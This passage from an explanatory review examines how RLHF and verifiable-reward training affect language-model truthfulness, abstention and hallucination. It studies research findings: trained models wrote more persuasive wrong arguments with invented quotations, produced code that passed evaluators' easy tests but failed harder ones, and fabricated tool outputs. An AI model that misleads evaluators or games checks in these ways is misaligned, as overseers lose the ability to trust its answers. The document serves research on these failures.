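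| | QuALITY, general reward | QuALITY, task-specific reward | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in how often people approved answers | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Judgements that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. People approved more answers mainly because they accepted more wrong ones. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the increase, which was 24.1 points with the task-specific reward on QuALITY and 18.3 points on APPS. After training with the task-specific reward, the readers did worse than chance.

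A lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the results either. The readers used the full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540 before). The error rate rose for between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the set-up, so the increase didn't come from a few gullible people.

The researchers also read the answers and the evaluators' comments. Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. One began by defending option A and ended by supporting option B, and the reader noticed. After RLHF, the arguments stuck to one option and supported it with quotations, some of them invented. In these examples the arguments became more coherent without becoming more accurate, and readers lost a clue that had helped them catch mistakes. The researchers did not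 count how often this happened. On APPS, their measurements showed that incorrect programs became more complicated and less neatly divided into functions after RLHF. One program written after RLHF passed all the evaluator's tests but only 27% of the tests in the dataset. The program written before RLHF for the same problem passed 58% of the dataset's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

As a control, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with true correctness as the reward. Accuracy improved, and people accepted far fewer wrong answers than after training on the imperfect rewards. On QuALITY, many readers said they were unsure, since nothing had rewarded the model for writing persuasive arguments. The control supports the idea that the imperfect rewards caused the problem, rather than PPO itself.

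### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind this experiment. At first they reproduced part of the result. With the general reward model on QuALITY, reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained model gave the same letter in about 98% of its answers. The SFT model that Wen and colleagues had released already chose option B 88.5% of the time.

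The code suggested two reasons. First, the reward models never received the story. They scored each argument from only the question, the two options and the argument itself, so they couldn't check quotations or claims about the plot. An appendix to the original paper lists these inputs without the story, but the main text doesn't discuss the omission. Second, the model received only the start of each story in training, fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that 86–88% didn't contain enough information to settle the question. This estimate depends on an LLM judge, but GPT-4o chose the right option more than 90% of the time when given the full story, so it seems competent at the task.

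In most cases, then, the model couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it. The model could still earn a higher score by arguing more persuasively for a guess. Chandna and colleagues therefore dispute that the experiment used a standard form of RLHF. They regard the missing text as two bugs that a developer would normally find and fix.

They then reran the experiment with the general reward model and the following changes.

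1. The model in training was Llama 3.1 8B, which can take in much longer texts than Llama 2 7B.
2. Both this model and the reward model received the whole story.
3. The model reasoned first and gave its answer at the end, and the reward model had more detailed instructions.

Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose with it. In the original set-up, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two options.

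Another run kept the new model and instructions but took the full stories away again. Accuracy stayed close to 50%, so the stories were necessary for the large improvement. In the original set-up, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose, but in this run it did not. The original decline must therefore have depended on the choice of model or instructions, not only on the missing text. The researchers did not test these two changes separately. They also removed the stories from the model and the reward model together, so the experiment can't show which removal mattered more.

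The re-examination also covers only one of the three set-ups, because each run took eight specialised processors about three days and the researchers had a small budget. They argue that the task-specific reward model must have the same problem, since it didn't receive the story either, but they did not rerun that experiment. They also had no human evaluators, which is a significant gap because the original paper's main claim is about people. A model that is right 72% of the time still gives wrong answers, and training could have made those answers more convincing while making them rarer. Chandna and colleagues reply that a model has to exploit its reward model before it can mislead people in the same way. That seems likely but not certain, since a reward can favour both true answers and persuasive arguments.

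According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers answered that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. The reward model without access to the article was meant to imitate people who don't have time to check every answer against a long text. They also said they had never told the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. They defended the shortened stories on the grounds that popular training software often cuts off long inputs and that smaller companies may lack the computing power to avoid this. The researchers still say the deception was unintended, but they accept that intention is a matter of degree.

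This reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the model in training. Raters do sometimes approve answers without reading the source, but the readers in this study had the passage and three minutes to consult it, so the reward model had less information than the people it was meant to imitate. The limits of human raters also don't justify withholding the passage from the model that has to answer questions about it. The experiment may fairly represent careless training, but it can't show how much RLHF misleads people when developers take ordinary care.

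### What a reward without the facts can teach

The QuALITY results are roughly what the covariance theorem predicts for a reward model without access to the story. Unless right answers tend to sound more plausible than wrong ones, the average covariance between score and truth is close to zero, and training has little effect on accuracy. Training can still make persuasive arguments more common, even if the model has no tendency to deceive.

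The programming results are harder to explain in this way. Every correct program passes the two easiest tests, so the reward there depended partly on correctness. Suppose that 35% of programs are correct, 30% are wrong but pass the two tests, and 35% fail at least one of them. Removing that last group would raise accuracy to 54%, but Wen and colleagues found hardly any improvement. The model may have learned habits that satisfied the easy tests but didn't carry over to the harder ones, which would support the original paper. But the code also truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. These limits could have held accuracy down and encouraged the dense style that confused the evaluators. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect on APPS, but they did not rerun the training to check.

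The APPS result is therefore still evidence that a reward for passing easy checks can make errors harder for people to find, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The QuALITY result supports the conclusion that a reward that doesn't depend on the truth can teach a model to be persuasive but not to be truthful, which is a narrower claim than the original paper's title suggests. When the reward model and the model in training both had the story, a reward based on human preferences came with a large gain in accuracy.

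## Experiments that reward only the final answer

In reward training on mathematics, a program can check final answers instead of raters or a reward model. This training usually raises maths scores, but its effect on accuracy elsewhere is less clear. Several teams have trained models on problems with checkable answers, then tested them on unanswerable questions, requests that need an unavailable tool, and factual questions.

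### Problems with no answer

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used PPO to train four small models on about 40,000 competition maths problems. A right answer earned one point and anything else earned zero. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. But all the problems had solutions, so that reply never earned a point.

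The researchers then tested the models on three sets of questions that nobody can answer. UMWP contains maths word problems, SelfAware contains factual questions such as where all aliens are located, and SUM contains competition problems that a language model had altered, for example by deleting a key fact. On UMWP, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of questions before training and 8% afterwards. Abstention fell for every model on every set, to between 0% and 16%.

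In one altered problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, leaving an average of $35\tfrac{7}{17}$. The original problem says the list starts at 1. Without that fact, many answers are possible, but a model with ordinary reward training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

This is the shift from abstaining to guessing that the theory predicts for questions outside the training data. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a position paper, calls it "attempt inflation" and describes it as the dominant effect. The size of the fall is uncertain because Shi and colleagues counted a response as abstaining only if the answer box contained the exact phrase "I don't know". A model that pointed out the missing fact without using that phrase would count as having answered.

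As a remedy, they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which "I don't know" counted as the right answer and earned a point. The reward still depended only on whether the answer was right or wrong. Each cell below gives the result of ordinary reward training, then the result with the mixed data.

| Model | Abstains on UMWP | Abstains on SelfAware | Accuracy on GSM8K (school maths) | Accuracy on AMC 2023 (competition maths) |
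|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |

The remedy worked well for the three larger models, with some loss of accuracy. The AMC results come from only 40 problems, though the researchers averaged eight runs. On MATH-500, a larger test, none of the Qwen models lost accuracy.

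Shi and colleagues used only the unanswerable questions from SelfAware, so a model that abstained from every factual question would have scored 100%. The result therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. The reward also never favours abstaining when a question has an answer the model doesn't know, so it teaches a model to spot defective questions rather than its own ignorance.

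The share of unanswerable problems matters too. Suppose a model can't tell whether a problem has a solution, and a share $u$ of such problems have none. Abstaining earns $u$ points on average. Answering earns $(1-u)p$, where $p$ is the chance of getting a solvable one right. Answering pays only if

$$p > \frac{u}{1-u}$$

If $u$ is 10%, the threshold is 11%, so the model should usually try to answer. If $u$ is 50%, the threshold is 100%, and the model should abstain even on problems it would probably solve. The experiments roughly fit this pattern. Mixing in 1% unanswerable problems had little effect on abstention, while mixing in 50% cut Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems from about 55% to 45%, and Llama's from 36% to 25%.

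Mixing can also fail altogether. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) tried it on search agents, which are models that look things up before they answer. One agent abstained from 52.2% of the test questions, while agents that had first gone through SFT ignored the unanswerable questions and kept answering.

Still, other work supports the idea that the training questions are a large part of the problem. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) trained four reasoning models on a mixture in which about 60% of the questions were unanswerable. Even a reward for accuracy alone made the models abstain more on unanswerable questions, and it lowered their accuracy on answerable ones by only about two percentage points. Their reasoning traces on unanswerable questions shortened only slightly, from an average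 of 1,261 tokens to 1,170. So a model can learn to abstain even with a right-or-wrong reward and long reasoning, at least when the prompt warns that information may be missing, as it did here.

Earlier training stages can have the same gap in their data. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested versions of Tülu 3 from successive stages of its training. On most kinds of unanswerable question, SFT and DPO made the model abstain more often, and the final RLVR stage made it abstain less. But on questions that lacked necessary context, abstention had already dropped sharply during SFT. The researchers suspect that the SFT examples included too few such questions.

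### Missing tools and longer reasoning

Many models can call tools, such as a search engine or a calculator, but may invent a tool or its output when they don't have the right one. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) built two tests of this around 296 tools. In the first, the user asks the model to use a tool, but none is available. In the second, the model has only an unsuitable tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both, the model should say that it lacks the necessary tool. When asked to look up a restaurant without any tools, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct claimed to have done so and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville".

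The researchers trained this model with GRPO on artificial tasks that require tools. Its hallucination rate rose as its reward rose. This rate is the share of test requests on which the model invented a tool, misused one or made up an answer. Every training task came with the tools it needed, so training never rewarded the model for detecting that one was missing.

A second experiment trained the model only on GSM8K, a set of maths problems that don't involve tools. The hallucination rates on both tests still rose steadily as the model got better at maths. Practice at calling tools can't explain this result, but the absence of impossible tasks might, since every GSM8K problem has an answer.

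Yin and colleagues repeated the tool training without asking the model to reason before it acted, to test whether reasoning contributed. They kept the data, reward and other settings the same. The table also includes two attempts to repair the model trained with reasoning.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Hallucination rate, no tool | Hallucination rate, unsuitable tool | Score on tool tasks |
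|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Reward training without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Reward training with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| With reasoning, plus a warning in the prompt | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| With reasoning, then DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

The reward increased hallucination fairly little without reasoning and far more with it. Yin and colleagues conclude that the rise is due more to reasoning than to reinforcement learning in general. However, the model that reasoned also learned the task much better. In all five rows, a higher score on tool tasks comes with more hallucination, so a growing readiness to call tools could account for both. Comparing the two kinds of training at equal scores would help separate these explanations. A general loss of the ability to follow instructions seems an unlikely cause, because the score on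 IFEval, a standard test of that ability, fell only from 62.4 to 59.8.

Models can also develop the problem without reward training. DeepSeek used SFT to train versions of Qwen and Llama to imitate DeepSeek R1's long reasoning traces, a process called distillation. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen version hallucinated on 74.3% of requests with no tool available, compared with 34.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

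A cleaner test of reasoning turns it on and off in the same model. Turning reasoning on raised Qwen3-8B's rate from 36.2% to 56.8% when it had an unsuitable tool, but only from 4.1% to 5.4% when it had no tool. Qwen3-32B's rates rose by about four points on each test. Reasoning while answering therefore seems to do some harm, but usually much less than training with reasoning did.

Longer reasoning doesn't help a model to abstain, either. Kirichenko and colleagues capped the reasoning of s1.1, another model trained by imitation, at limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Accuracy rose with the longer limits, but abstention did not improve on a version of GSM8K with missing context, and it got worse on UMWP. Expressions of doubt often appeared in the traces but not in the final answers. Tsvilodub and colleagues likewise found that models detected the missing information within roughly the first quarter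 of the trace, then carried on. In such cases the model hasn't learned to stop when it detects the problem.

Yin and colleagues also compared the model's internal activations before and after training, using a similarity scale where 1 means identical. After maths training, similarity stayed above 0.9 on maths problems but fell below 0.75 in some layers on tool requests, which suggests that training disturbed the model's handling of tools in particular. But after training on tool tasks, the activations shifted by similar amounts on tool requests and maths problems, so it is doubtful that this explanation applies generally.

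The warning in the prompt against using tools the model hadn't been given barely helped. DPO worked better, using training pairs that favored answers in which the model admitted that a tool was missing, or used it correctly if it was there. The researchers describe the loss of task performance as unavoidable, but testing two remedies isn't enough to show that. Neither remedy changed the reward training itself, for example by including tasks with a missing tool and rewarding the model for saying so. The model was also still better at tool tasks after DPO than before any training.

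### Reward training or imitation?

*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) compares six pairs of models with and without reasoning training. It uses TruthfulQA, HalluQA (a similar test in Chinese) and part of HaluEval, in which the model has to say which of two answers is correct. The reasoning models did worse on all three. The first three rows below come from this comparison, and the last from the researchers' later results. Each cell gives the share of truthful or correct answers without and then with reasoning training.

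| Models | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0%, 45.2% | 70.6%, 51.8% | 59.1%, 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, distilled Qwen 7B | 36.7%, 6.9% | 38.4%, 11.6% | 32.0%, 3.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, distilled Llama 8B | 26.4%, 8.8% | 36.7%, 14.6% | 12.2%, 4.6% |
| GPT-4o, o1 | 59.0%, 62.4% | 62.6%, 70.2% | 53.1%, 56.0% |

Li and Ng blame reinforcement learning, but four of their six reasoning models were distilled, meaning they learned by imitating another model. The distilled models in the table also have the largest drops. The HaluEval scores are suspect too, because guessing between two answers would give 50%. A model that scores 11.6% must often be failing to give a usable answer, which is different from getting facts wrong. OpenAI's o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three tests, although the two models may differ in more than their reasoning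 training.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares reward training with imitation in a controlled experiment, using copies of Qwen3-14B-Base trained on the same maths problems. One copy was trained using GRPO with a reward for right answers. Two others imitated a larger model's correct solutions, which included long reasoning for one copy but not for the other.

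| Training on maths problems | HaluEval accuracy | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 69.2% |
| Reward for the final answer | 40.7% | 70.0% |
| Imitation of long reasoning | 2.3% | 42.3% |
| Imitation of short solutions | 3.3% | 41.4% |

The reward slightly improved the HaluEval score, while imitation reduced it to almost zero. Instruction following also fell, which suggests that the imitating models often failed to use the required format, so these scores don't measure how much factual knowledge they lost. Even so, the experiment shows that poor results from a distilled model are weak evidence against reward training.

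Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, also found gains from ordinary GRPO with a final-answer reward. All three models they trained improved on both HaluEval and TruthfulQA, by 1.0 to 8.6 points. Their training data was mostly maths but included 2,000 factual questions from HotpotQA, which may have helped.

These gains are compatible with the losses on unanswerable questions. HaluEval and TruthfulQA both give credit for reaching a correct answer, which a final-answer reward trains a model to do. On unanswerable questions, the same habit leads to errors because the right response is to give no answer.

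### False steps before right answers

A final-answer reward can still do damage that these tests miss, because GRPO also reinforces any false statement in reasoning that leads to a right answer. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) illustrate this in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* with a reasoning trace in which the model places Mount Everest in Arizona, retracts the claim and still gives the right answer.

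To see whether models learn such falsehoods, they trained six open models on general-knowledge questions and on questions about the stories in QuALITY. They took false statements from traces with correct answers and turned each into a multiple-choice question, with the falsehood as one of four options. Then they checked how often the model picked it before and after the update. The rate rose by 4.83 percentage points on average, compared with 0.17 for falsehoods from questions not used in training. Models learned the falsehoods they had retracted almost as strongly as the others. They also became less likely to abstain when asked about them.

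The effect was generally strongest on questions that the models rarely got right, probably because GRPO gives a larger advantage to rare right answers. Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge that choosing a falsehood from a list doesn't mean that a model would state it unprompted, but the probability of the model writing the falsehood in reply to the original question also rose sharply after the update. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports that, in small reasoning models, GRPO with a final-answer reward increased the unfaithful content in traces that ended in a correct answer.

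Li and Ng had already suspected that errors in the intermediate steps led to wrong answers. They read the answers to 200 HaluEval questions that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong and DeepSeek-V3 got right, and traced most of the errors to a faulty step. Their theoretical explanation has three parts.

- **Unstable updates.** If a model succeeds with probability $p$, the basic policy-gradient update is zero for every failed attempt. Its variance relative to the square of its mean is $(1-p)/p$, which is 1 at a success rate of 50% and 99 at a success rate of 1%.
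- **Random exploration.** To find rare successes, the model has to keep trying varied answers, many of them false.
- **Dead ends.** A model that always gives the same wrong answer gets no signal to change.

The first and third points explain why training may fail to remove an error, but not why it would add new ones. The second applies mainly while the model is still searching, and Li and Ng assume this need for exploration rather than measure it. A more direct explanation for new errors is that training reinforces false steps in traces that reach the correct answer, and this explanation has experimental support.

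Their remedy, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), checks each sentence of the reasoning against evidence such as Wikipedia passages.

1. A checker gives the sentence +1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise.
2. The average of these scores is added to the usual point for a right answer, and GRPO computes the advantage from the total.
3. If the answer has a positive advantage but a sentence contradicts the evidence, the sign is reversed for that sentence's tokens. A supported sentence in an answer with a negative advantage also has its sign reversed.

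A trace that places Clara Voss in Oslo but correctly dates her doctorate to 1926 could therefore become more likely overall even though the sentence about Oslo becomes less likely.

Li and Ng used FSPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Base on 8,000 maths problems and 2,000 factual questions with evidence. The model's score rose from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA, from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval and from 65.2% to 89.5% on GSM8K. Any reward training would have produced some of this gain, but FSPO also beat ordinary GRPO on HaluEval and MATH-500 when both were trained on the same data. When Hu and colleagues reran FSPO on three other models, it beat GRPO on HaluEval for two of them but lost to GRPO on TruthfulQA for two. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) also penalises unsupported steps, and reports fewer hallucinations with no loss of correct answers.

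FSPO needs outside evidence, but many false steps concern facts that the model already knows. Hu and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 2,500 problems and had a larger model find the faulty step in each wrong answer. If the step contained a factual error, they asked the small model about that fact in a separate question. In 68% of the wrong answers, it then got the fact right. Only 11% came from a gap in its knowledge, and the rest conflicted with the context. With a different judge, the 68% figure was 59%, so the exact share is uncertain, but this was the most common kind of error with both judges.

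GRPO already samples eight answers to each question. In their method, SSC-GRPO, the model checks whether each step of an answer agrees with the reasoning in the other seven. Agreement with a correct answer counts four times as much as agreement with a wrong one. Steps with more agreement than the rest of their trace get a more favourable advantage, with the adjustment limited to 20% in either direction.

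After this training, errors about known facts fell from 22.8% to 16.9% of all answers, while errors from missing knowledge hardly changed. That comparison is with the untrained model, so ordinary GRPO might have achieved part of the improvement. The method scored between 0.6 and 2.6 points higher than GRPO on HaluEval, TruthfulQA and HotpotQA, but training took over 40% longer. The method also can't detect an error that all eight answers share. If every trace places Voss in Oslo, that false step looks as reliable as a true one.

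## Experiments that reward correct short answers and admissions of ignorance

Reward training on factual questions can lower the share of wrong answers in three ways. The model can learn new facts, get better at retrieving facts from memory or from a document, or answer fewer questions. Telling these apart requires counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

### Better recall from a right-or-wrong reward

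*Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward training helps a model recall facts. The models answered without documents or written reasoning, so improved written reasoning could not explain a higher score. GRPO sampled five answers to each question. An answer earned one point if a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged that it matched the reference answer, and zero otherwise.

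The researchers also made sure the models weren't just memorising training answers. For each test question, they looked up the most similar training questions and dropped the test question if a language model classified any of these as asking about the same fact. This removed 310 of the 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions (NQ), a set of questions people had typed into Google.

The table gives the share of right answers for Llama-3.1-8B, which the researchers trained separately for each test.

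| Training | TriviaQA | NQ | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 30.2% | 23.5% | 5.4% |
| SFT on the reference answers | 62.4% | 29.5% | 29.5% | 5.4% |
| DPO | 64.4% | 30.5% | 24.5% | 5.1% |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 65.2% | 36.7% | 27.8% | 5.5% |
| GRPO | 69.9% | 46.4% | 31.4% | 4.7% |

GRPO did best on every test except SimpleQA, where nothing helped. Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B gained 13 and 14 points on NQ. Larger models gained as much, with Qwen2.5-72B rising from 34.6% to 49.6%. After training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.1%, almost matching the untrained 72B model. PPO worked about as well as GRPO. Training on one set of questions usually improved scores on the others, except on SimpleQA.

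Each of the other methods lacks something that GRPO has. In rejection fine-tuning, the model samples answers and imitates one of the right ones, so it never learns to avoid its wrong ones. DPO used pairs of the reference answer and the model's most common wrong answer, but these pairs stayed fixed while the model changed. SFT has both limitations. Yang and colleagues conclude that a model needs to learn from its own current answers and from the contrast between right and wrong. The NQ results support this, but the PopQA results are less clear because SFT came close to GRPO there, and for Qwen the two were practically equal (22.1% and 22.3%).

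Extra computation at test time helped less than training did. Taking the most common of 32 answers from an untrained model barely helped, and a prompt to reason before answering helped more, but inconsistently. The size of the gain from training still depends on the untrained model's score. In the *TruthRL* experiments, which used a reasoning prompt and a different judge, the same untrained Llama model got 43.9% on NQ.

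One language model both gave the rewards and graded the tests, so the researchers compared its verdicts with human labels on 200 outputs. The judge never accepted an answer that people rejected, which is good evidence that the models hadn't learned to fool it. But it wrongly rejected 11 right answers in the 100 outputs from before training and only 5 in the 100 from after. As a result, accuracy in this sample rose by 14 points by the judge's verdicts but by 8 points by the human labels. The sample is too small to correct the main results, but some of the gain they show may come from answers becoming easier to grade.

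A change of format is probably not the main cause, though. Llama reached only 32.1% on NQ when the reward required an exact match with the reference, which should teach the expected format even better. Yang and colleagues explain that under this reward, correct answers worded differently from the reference count as wrong, so the model has too few successes to learn from.

### Known answers move forward

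The models can't have learned the answers to the test questions from training on other facts. To find out where the new right answers came from, the researchers sampled 128 answers to each test question from the untrained models. They then looked at the NQ questions that an untrained model got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token.

Training fixed the answer about 52% of the time when 9 to 16 of the 128 samples were right, and about 84% of the time when at least 65 were right. Even when none were right, training fixed 6–13% of the answers.

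Pass@k, the share of questions with at least one right answer among k samples, shows the same pattern. With one or two samples, the trained models did as well as the untrained ones did with 16 or 32. The gap was much smaller when both had 256 samples, so the untrained models could already produce most of the right answers occasionally. Training mainly made these answers more frequent and added few new ones.

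But a right answer among 256 samples may be luck. A model that has learned nothing about Clara Voss could still produce 1926 by giving enough different years, so pass@256 overstates what a model has learned. If training had only made each model's most common answer more likely, voting would have worked just as well. It didn't, so training must have changed which answer was most common, even for facts that it didn't cover. The experiments don't show whether training strengthened recall in general or taught the models what kind of answer the questions call for, such as a full date or only a year.

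The hardest questions were the most useful for training. Yang and colleagues grouped the questions by how often the untrained model got them right, then trained on equal-sized samples from three of the groups.

| Right answers among 128 samples | Share of the full gain from training on this group alone |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83% |
| 3–64 | 70% |
| 65 or more | 31% |

The gains from training on each group overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Questions with no right answers made up only about 18% of the training data, yet combining them with the middle group recovered the full gain. This is surprising because GRPO provides no learning signal when all the sampled answers to a question are wrong, and many developers discard problems that the starting model almost never solves.

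This happens because a model can have a small chance of answering correctly and still fail in all 128 samples. If it gives the right answer 0.5% of the time, there is a 53% chance that none of 128 samples will be right. Training sampled five answers to each question in each of eight passes through the data, so the model has an 18% chance of at least one success in those 40 attempts, even if it doesn't improve along the way. When only one of the five answers is right, training makes it more likely to appear again by giving it an advantage of +2, compared with +0.5 for each right answer when four are right.

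The untrained models got only 4–5% of SimpleQA questions right, apparently too few for training to work. This agrees with Shapira and colleagues' theorem, in which a reward can only reweight answers that the starting model sometimes gives.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

The models in these experiments had to name an answer every time. *TruthRL* let models abstain and tested its three-valued reward (+1 for right, 0 for abstaining, −1 for wrong). Wei and colleagues trained models with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions that each come with up to 50 web pages. They then tested the models on CRAG, NQ, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, the last two of which require combining several facts. Every prompt asked for reasoning and told the model to reply "I don't know" if it was uncertain.

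They compared this method with several others, including R-Tuning, which uses imitation to teach models to abstain. For R-Tuning, they sampled 256 answers to each training question. If none were right, they changed the reference answer to "I don't know" before SFT. The table gives averages over the four tests for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Training | Right, no documents | Wrong, no documents | Abstained, no documents | Right, with documents | Wrong, with documents | Abstained, with documents |
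|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Ordinary SFT | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0.0% | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0.0% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
| Two-valued reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Without documents, the three-valued reward cut wrong answers by 32.6 points and right answers by 1.1 points, so the whole improvement came from answering less often. With documents, wrong answers fell by 35.3 points and right answers rose by 6.7, so additional right answers account for about a fifth of the improvement. The paper's headline result, a drop in wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4%, is for CRAG with documents. Right answers rose by 7.8 points there, about a third of the drop.

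The two-valued reward produced more right answers than the three-valued one. With documents, it raised the share of right answers by 14.5 points and reduced errors, even though the model almost stopped abstaining. Without documents, it raised that share by only 4.6 points, and errors rose by 10.2 points because the model guessed where it had previously abstained. This suggests that much of what the model learned was how to find answers in the documents. When the untrained model was given documents, it gave more right answers but also slightly more wrong ones, because it abstained less. Documents did reduce the errors of untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 61.4% to 46.5%.

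Abstaining more often is useful if the model skips questions it would have answered wrongly. Without documents, the untrained Llama model was right in 38% of its attempts. If training had made it skip more questions at random, it would have answered only about 19% of all questions correctly. Instead it answered 31% correctly, and 60% of its attempts were right. On the CRAG questions that hardly any of the methods could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time, while the models trained with SFT and the two-valued reward were wrong almost every time. The model had evidently learned something about which questions it could answer. The result was less favorable for Qwen, whose abstentions rose from 15.9% to 68.5% while its right answers fell from 22.7% to 18.6%.

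The Llama model trained with the three-valued reward was cautious in maths only where caution was useful. On GSM8K, it abstained on 2.7% of problems and solved slightly more than before, while the R-Tuning model abstained on 91.3%.

A larger reward for abstaining can reduce both errors and right answers. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 reduced errors on CRAG from 19.4% to 15.8% and right answers from 56.6% to 50.5%. Lowering it to −0.5 instead raised errors to 26.9% but right answers by only about a point. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that the size of this reward controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination.

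The choice of judge had a larger effect than any of these settings. When Wei and colleagues replaced the LLM judge with a rule-based check, the model got almost nothing right and abstained on about 96% of the CRAG questions. This may be because a rule-based check rejects many right answers for their wording, so that attempting an answer earns less reward on average than abstaining, even when the model knows the fact.

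### When abstention takes over

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *KARL* that the three-valued reward can make models far too cautious even with a good judge. They trained two models on NQ without documents and compared the usual rewards with their own method.

| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| | Two-valued reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
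| | Three-valued reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| | KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| | Two-valued reward | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| | Three-valued reward | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| | KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

With the three-valued reward, Qwen gave about half as many right answers as before training. Gao and colleagues trace this to the start of training, when most groups of sampled answers that affect abstention contain only errors and abstentions. In these groups abstaining always has the positive advantage, so the model can learn to abstain before it has found the right answers it could give. In one run with small batches, it soon abstained on every question, so all the rewards were equal and learning stopped.

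KARL makes the reward for abstaining depend on the other sampled answers in the group. The model loses a point for abstaining if at least one of those answers is right, just as it does for an error, and gains a point if none are. In the first of two training stages, half of the questions use an ordinary right-or-wrong reward so that the model practises recalling answers. In the second, all questions use the new reward. When the researchers used the right-or-wrong reward for every question in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining completely and never started again, because the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce.

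KARL gives more right answers than the plain three-valued reward but also more wrong ones, so which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. On the researchers' own combined score, KARL does better for both models. If wrong answers are simply subtracted from right ones, KARL does better for Llama (26.0 against 23.4), but the plain reward does better for Qwen (6.8 against 2.1).

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, explain how a model can stop answering even questions that it gets right. In their simplified model, a number $v$ determines the probability of attempting an answer, $\sigma(v)$. For one question, training changes $v$ at the rate

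$$\sigma'(v)\,\big[\,m - \beta\,(v - v_0)\,\big]$$

where $m$ is the average score for attempting the question and $v_0$ is the starting value of $v$. The second term in the brackets comes from the KL penalty and pulls the model back towards its old behaviour. But the factor $\sigma'(v)$, which equals $\sigma(v)(1-\sigma(v))$, multiplies both terms. It is 0.25 when the model attempts half the questions and 0.01 when it attempts 1% of them. As answers become rare, the reward and the KL penalty both lose their influence, so neither brings the answers back.

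If each question had its own $v$, this would do little harm, since $m$ is positive for easy questions. But in a real network, all questions share the same parameters, so when most attempts lose points, training on the hard questions can make the model less likely to answer the easy ones too.

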